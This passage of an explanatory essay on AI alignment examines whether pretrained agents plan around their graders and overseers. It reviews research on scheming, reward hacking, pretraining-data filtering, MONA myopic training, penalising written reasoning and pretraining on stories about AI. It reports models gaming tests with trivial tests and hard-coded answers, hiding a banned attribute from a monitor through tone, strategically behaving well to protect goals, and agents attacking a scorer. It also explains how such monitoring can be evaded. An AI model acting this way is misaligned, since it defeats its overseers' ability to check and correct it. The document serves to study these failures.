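Adding impatience to the grid example shows why this is hard. (This calculation is an illustration, not a result from these sources.) Suppose the robot values a visit to B that is *t* episodes away at $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is below 1. Going to B immediately is worth 1. If *T* episodes of training remain and *D* episodes follow them, behaving well until training ends is worth

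$$\gamma^T\,\frac{1-\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

With two training episodes and three afterwards, waiting is worth about 2.2 to a robot that discounts each episode by 10%, but only 0.44 to one that discounts by 50%. If 1,000 training episodes remain, waiting is better than heading straight for B only for a robot that discounts each episode by about 0.5% or less, however long it expects to run afterwards. In that case, a robot whose discount fell from 5% to 4% would still head straight for B, so caring slightly more about later episodes would earn it no extra reward for training to reinforce.

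Carlsmith makes the same point about a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. It is hard to believe that a tiny change to his brain would make him devote himself to the distant future. One reader of the essay objected that people sometimes do change this suddenly, after hearing an argument for it. Carlsmith doesn't rule out a small change having this effect, since people once found it equally hard to believe that eyes could evolve in small steps. He also describes an easier case, in which a model already has a weak long-term drive among many others and training gradually gives it more influence. Pretraining might provide such a drive if it leaves the model able to portray characters with long-term aims.

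### When the goal is reward

The essay sets reward-seeking models aside, but a 2026 forum post suggests that they can become schemers without first acquiring an unrelated goal. A model might want reward only for the current episode, or for every copy of itself in every episode. Text about AI usually refers to a system by its model name, as if all its conversations belonged to one individual. Pretraining may therefore give a model a broad idea of what counts as itself. If RL then teaches it to want reward, it may want reward for all the copies.

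This avoids much of the difficulty with small steps, because the model needs only a wider idea of who receives the reward. There is little evidence so far. The post cites a model that researchers had built to exploit its graders. When asked to write instructions for detecting such exploits, it reasoned about how to weaken the instructions, although nobody would use them to score that episode.

RL can also push the other way. In one kind of training, a model first does a task and then, in a separate episode, earns reward for honestly reporting what it did wrong. A model that cares about all episodes might conceal an exploit so that developers don't fix it, which would lose it reward on the report. Training might then narrow its concern to the current episode or teach it to hide its wider aim. Among reward-seeking models in the near future, the post's main author tentatively expected 55% to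 care only about the current episode, 25% to care about later ones and protect that goal from training, and 20% to care about later ones without protecting the goal.

*Scheming AIs* proposes an *honest test*, in which developers give a model credible evidence that bad behaviour will earn reward in this episode. A model that wants only this episode's reward should behave badly and so reveal its motive. A schemer may refuse, because it expects to gain more later by seeming trustworthy. Developers therefore can't tell from a refusal whether a model is honest or scheming. And if they simply penalise the bad behaviour that the test reveals, they may teach the model to be more careful next time.

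### What would count in favour of each side?

If early knowledge mainly helps training find the base goal, a model's mistakes should look like honest misunderstandings and become rarer as it learns what its developers mean. It should still behave well when it has convincing evidence that nobody will score or retrain it. Across checkpoints, it should also act on the base goal before it shows any concern for what happens after an episode.

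If early knowledge mainly helps a model protect a goal other than the one training is meant to instil, the model should behave well when it predicts that training can still change it, and pursue that same goal across different tasks when it predicts that training no longer can. A single lapse wouldn't be enough to show this, because a model that had learned a bad habit or misread an instruction could produce one too.

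The evidence so far doesn't fit either prediction neatly. The late o3 checkpoint's broken promises are evidence against the view that training had made honesty its goal, but they don't show that it was protecting some other goal. In 2023, the essay's author said that the only misaligned models he had seen were toy cases that researchers had built on purpose, apart from one simulation of evolution. Since then, MacDiarmid and colleagues' reward-hacking models have strategically behaved well to protect their goals. The researchers had deliberately given those models the means to cheat, so the result shows that a knowledgeable model can learn to behave this way, but not how often ordinary training would lead to it.

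## What can still keep a knowledgeable agent's planning narrow?

Developers can try to keep an agent's planning narrow by removing knowledge, removing the reward for using it, or changing what the agent associates with that knowledge. Removing the reward has the most direct experimental support, but the best-developed method only discourages plans that pay off in later steps, and still rewards an agent for pleasing whoever judges the current step. Removing knowledge works well for a technical specialty, but probably much less well for knowledge about people and institutions. Changing associations can greatly affect what a model chooses, but not necessarily what it takes into account.

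### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers control what an agent trained from scratch knows through its environment. If nothing the coding agent observes depends on the reviewer, it can't learn about her. A pretrained agent has read about reviewers before it enters the environment, so developers would have to remove that knowledge from the pretraining text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology related to biological weapons out of pretraining data, using fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. A blocklist flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms. The strictest filter removed all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder one used a small classifier to restore harmless documents to the data for the last part of base training.

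The filtered models did about as well as chance on questions about the topic when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Their general abilities didn't noticeably suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, while a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard but didn't affect the filtered models.

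As the researchers acknowledge, 10,000 steps is not a lot. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and they expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training text than computing power.

The protection failed when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology paper abstracts and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well. They lacked the facts but could understand and use them when the abstract supplied them, much as an agent that has never heard of a reviewer can use what it finds in her calendar.

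### Why people are harder to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but seems less able to prevent general tendencies, such as writing toxic text, that don't depend on precise facts. They don't discuss knowledge of people and institutions, but much of it is neither precise nor confined to a few documents. Novels, news reports and office emails all show people checking each other's work. If Andreas is right that predicting text teaches a model to infer what writers want, a model could learn that people judge work even if no document explained it.

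The coding agent also needs some of this knowledge to do its job. It can't write good tests without knowing what tests are for, or explain its patch usefully without some idea of who will read the explanation. Even if developers removed this knowledge, the agent would relearn much of it from its working environment. A code repository may contain test files, comments from reviewers and instructions for getting a patch approved.

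More specialised facts are better candidates for filtering. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help a model work out when someone is reading it. Like the biology, such discussions probably make up a small part of the web. Removing them wouldn't stop the coding agent from considering that someone might check its work, but it could make the agent less able to predict how.

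Incomplete filtering might also help, because it restores some of the difficulty of learning that pretraining had removed. As in the puzzle with the key and the hammer, RL is much less likely to make a habit of something the agent rarely tries. A filter that makes a thought ten times rarer could therefore prevent a habit from forming in a short RL run, although a run ten times as long would cancel the benefit.

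### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers can instead leave the knowledge in place and make it less useful for earning reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to do this for plans that take several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method works as follows:

1. The agent takes a step, such as writing tests for a function.
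2. Training scores the immediate result, if there is one.
3. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, scores how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually comes of it.
4. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour at that step using only these two scores.
5. The agent takes its next step, which training scores separately in the same way.

Ordinary RL makes an action at step *i* more likely if it increases the total reward from that step to the last step, *T* (leaving out any discount for delay):

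$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$$

MONA replaces this total with the immediate reward *r*ᴵ plus the overseer's approval *r*ᴬ:

$$r_i^I + r_i^A$$

The agent can still carry out long plans, because the overseer approves of steps that look useful for later. But it gets no reward for a step that helps only in a way the overseer doesn't foresee. If the coding agent discovered that a certain kind of comment makes reviewers skip the rest of a patch, ordinary RL could reinforce the comment because the patch was later approved. Under MONA, the comment would be reinforced only if it looked like a good idea to the overseer when the agent wrote it.

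### The experiment with code and tests

Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small commercial model from 2024, solve short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a problem, and another model rated whether they were valid and correct, but not how well they covered the problem. It then wrote the code, and the reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test rating counted a tenth as much as the code reward.

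This gives the agent a reason to write easy tests. The table shows how, using invented numbers and ignoring the length penalty:

| Tests the agent writes | Rating of the tests, after weighting | Reward for the code | Credit to test-writing under ordinary RL | Credit to test-writing under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

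The researchers trained the model ten times with each method on 649 problems, using the same ratings and rewards for both. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary RL was writing one trivial test and repeating it ten times. When asked to sort a list, it used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in all ten tests, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later in training, its code returned a constant. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. The MONA agent earned less of the reward measured in training, but its code did better on thorough tests that neither agent had seen.

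Both agents had tried easy tests during training, so MONA's advantage didn't come only from failing to discover the trick. However, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. They say this probably affected what it explored.

In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, Filan (2025) asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner thought that the rating model gave thorough tests slightly higher ratings even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone, but he expected that a model would still not write trivial tests, because it wouldn't start out writing them and training wouldn't push it to.

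Whether MONA keeps an agent's planning narrow depends on what the agent tends to do before RL. If the overseer rates a narrow plan and a wide one equally, MONA training favors neither, so a pretrained agent may continue with whichever plan its pretraining made more likely.

### What narrowness costs

An agent that can only use plans its overseer understands loses good plans along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method, MONA, will almost always earn less reward than ordinary RL. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, that looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved of the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

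A simpler experiment shows how much depends on the overseer. An agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can earn more by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from data the MONA team released. Under ordinary RL, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task properly 7.7% of the time. Under MONA, it never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time.

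The overseer in that comparison was ideal, because the researchers computed its approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended. When Heath replaced it with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, the best run still showed no cheating, but the agent did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. These were very short pilot runs by one independent researcher, and Heath attributes the failure mainly to too little training. Neither these runs nor the 99.9% figure can establish how well a realistic overseer would do.

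In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for current systems because they expected that developers could notice and fix reward hacking before it did serious harm. That expectation looks less safe since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to learn how a scorer worked. But MONA still reduces performance, and there is no published measurement of how much it does so for a coding agent that takes hundreds of steps.

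### Which wider plans still pay

MONA limits how far ahead training rewards the agent for looking, but not which people the agent considers. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simplified causal model, that the agent loses its incentive to control later states and rewards but keeps its incentive to control the current approval, which they say includes making a human rater believe an action will turn out well. The coding agent would still gain by thinking about what its overseer likes, and might gain more because every step now depends on approval.

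An agent can also still gain reward by cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer, despite a penalty for long code meant to discourage this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that cheating in one step is easier to detect, so developers should make steps small enough to judge accurately. If the coding agent submits a whole patch as one step, it is still rewarded for everything it does within that patch to impress the reviewer.

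The overseer must also not base its approval on results. In one version of an experiment on loan applications, researchers had a fixed copy of a model finish the task and used its score as the approval. The agent learned to influence the copy, and the cheating returned. This rules out the method, even though running the rest of a task is usually much easier than asking an expert whether a step makes sense.

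An agent trained from scratch has nearly no reason to develop a multi-step plan if the plan isn't rewarded, although it might still find one by accident. A pretrained agent can learn such a plan from text. Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA removes only the incentive from RL, and that a model with a settled character might pursue reward hacks that its training doesn't encourage. A pretrained agent also starts with a good idea of what pleases human raters, which an agent trained from scratch would have to work out from its scores.

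MONA can remove an existing habit if the overseer disapproves of it. When the researchers started the grid agent with a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent learned to do the task properly under MONA in about as many steps as when it started from scratch. But the agent was a tiny network with no other source of knowledge about cameras, and its overseer was ideal.

### Penalising what the agent writes

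Developers could also lower the payoff more directly, by penalising the agent whenever its written reasoning mentions the grader. The objection is that this may remove the words and leave the reasoning. Suppose that planning around the grader earns the agent an extra reward *b*, and that writing about the grader costs it a penalty *p*:

| What the agent does | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Plans around the grader and writes about it | *b* − *p* |
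| Plans around the grader without writing about it | *b* |
| Ignores the grader | 0 |

However large the penalty is, an agent gets the most reward by planning around the grader without writing that reasoning down. The penalty narrows the agent's planning only if the agent can't do this or almost never tries.

Too little reasoning can sometimes keep an agent's planning narrow, since models recall some facts only if they reason first. But Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness without writing about graders, so a model can consider some things without putting them into words. So when o3's written reasoning contained less metagaming in one test after alignment training, that didn't show that it had stopped thinking about oversight.

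The loan experiment shows how a model can use information that its text appears to leave out. Gemini 1.5 Flash had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accept or reject the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that the right answer always matched nationality (accept the Welsh, reject the English) but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. With one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

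$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

Under ordinary RL, the agent scored above 0.4 and incurred almost no penalty. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, so it must have been using nationality. It conveyed this information through the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

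This doesn't prove that the penalty caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The agent still didn't mention nationality, and still conveyed it through its tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before RL, and that RL then built on that tendency. The experiment does support the part of the objection that matters most here, that text which never mentions a fact is poor evidence that the fact plays no part in the plan. It leaves open whether penalties make models hide their reasoning about graders.

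An agent trained from scratch on code alone would have no written reasoning to penalise. The problem arises because pretraining gives the agent a language to reason in and many ways to convey an idea without stating it explicitly.

### Changing what the knowledge goes with

Pretraining also gives a model expectations about how AI systems behave, and developers can change those expectations by changing the pretraining text. An agent trained from scratch hasn't been trained on stories about AI, so its developers could change its associations only by changing the tasks it learns from.

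Tice and colleagues tested the approach by training four models on data that differed only in its material about AI. They trained one on the full data and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on the full data plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AI systems that misbehaved in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems that behaved well in the same sorts of situation. The two sets together contained almost 15 million documents, written as news articles, research papers, stories and so on.

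The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with a choice of two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents covered situations from about two-thirds of the scenarios, and the researchers held back the rest to see whether the effect would carry over. The table shows how often each model chose the misbehaving option before any later training:

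| What the model read about AI | Scenarios the documents covered | Scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Full data plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Full data plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. It was also easier, since developers don't have to find everything harmful written about AI.

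All four models then went through the same later training, on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers also prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the full data misbehaved in 34% of the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model also trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI misbehaved less than the full-data model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour might make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

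The documents still helped when they were added late in base training. Adding them only during about the last 10% gave most of the benefit, with about a tenth as many tokens of invented text. Adding them only in the final 1% worked almost as well after the later training, with the model misbehaving 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. A company could therefore try this on a base model it already has. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell by 2–4 percentage points.

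These are small models, trained once each and tested on two-option questions. The later training didn't include RL, an important omission because RL made o3 think about its grader more often. The extra documents also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment. In some experiments, an RL prompt that gave models permission to exploit the grader had limited this misalignment.

The results concern what a model chooses, and a model can choose better without planning more narrowly. Many of the documents describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and decides against it. A coding agent that learned from them might think about oversight more often and behave well when it does. For many purposes, that agent would be better than one that never thinks about its reviewer, since a considerate plan for the invoice bug should take into account the person who has to read the patch.

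To narrow the plan itself, the documents would have to show AI systems fixing bugs without considering who scores them. Tice and colleagues didn't test such documents, and there are reasons to doubt that their effect would survive RL. Jose and Stastny found that documents could change what a model said about reward hacking without limiting how far the hacking spread. And if RL has already taught the agent to seek reward, it may treat such documents as evidence about what its grader will reward, as the late o3 checkpoint did with the documents about honesty.
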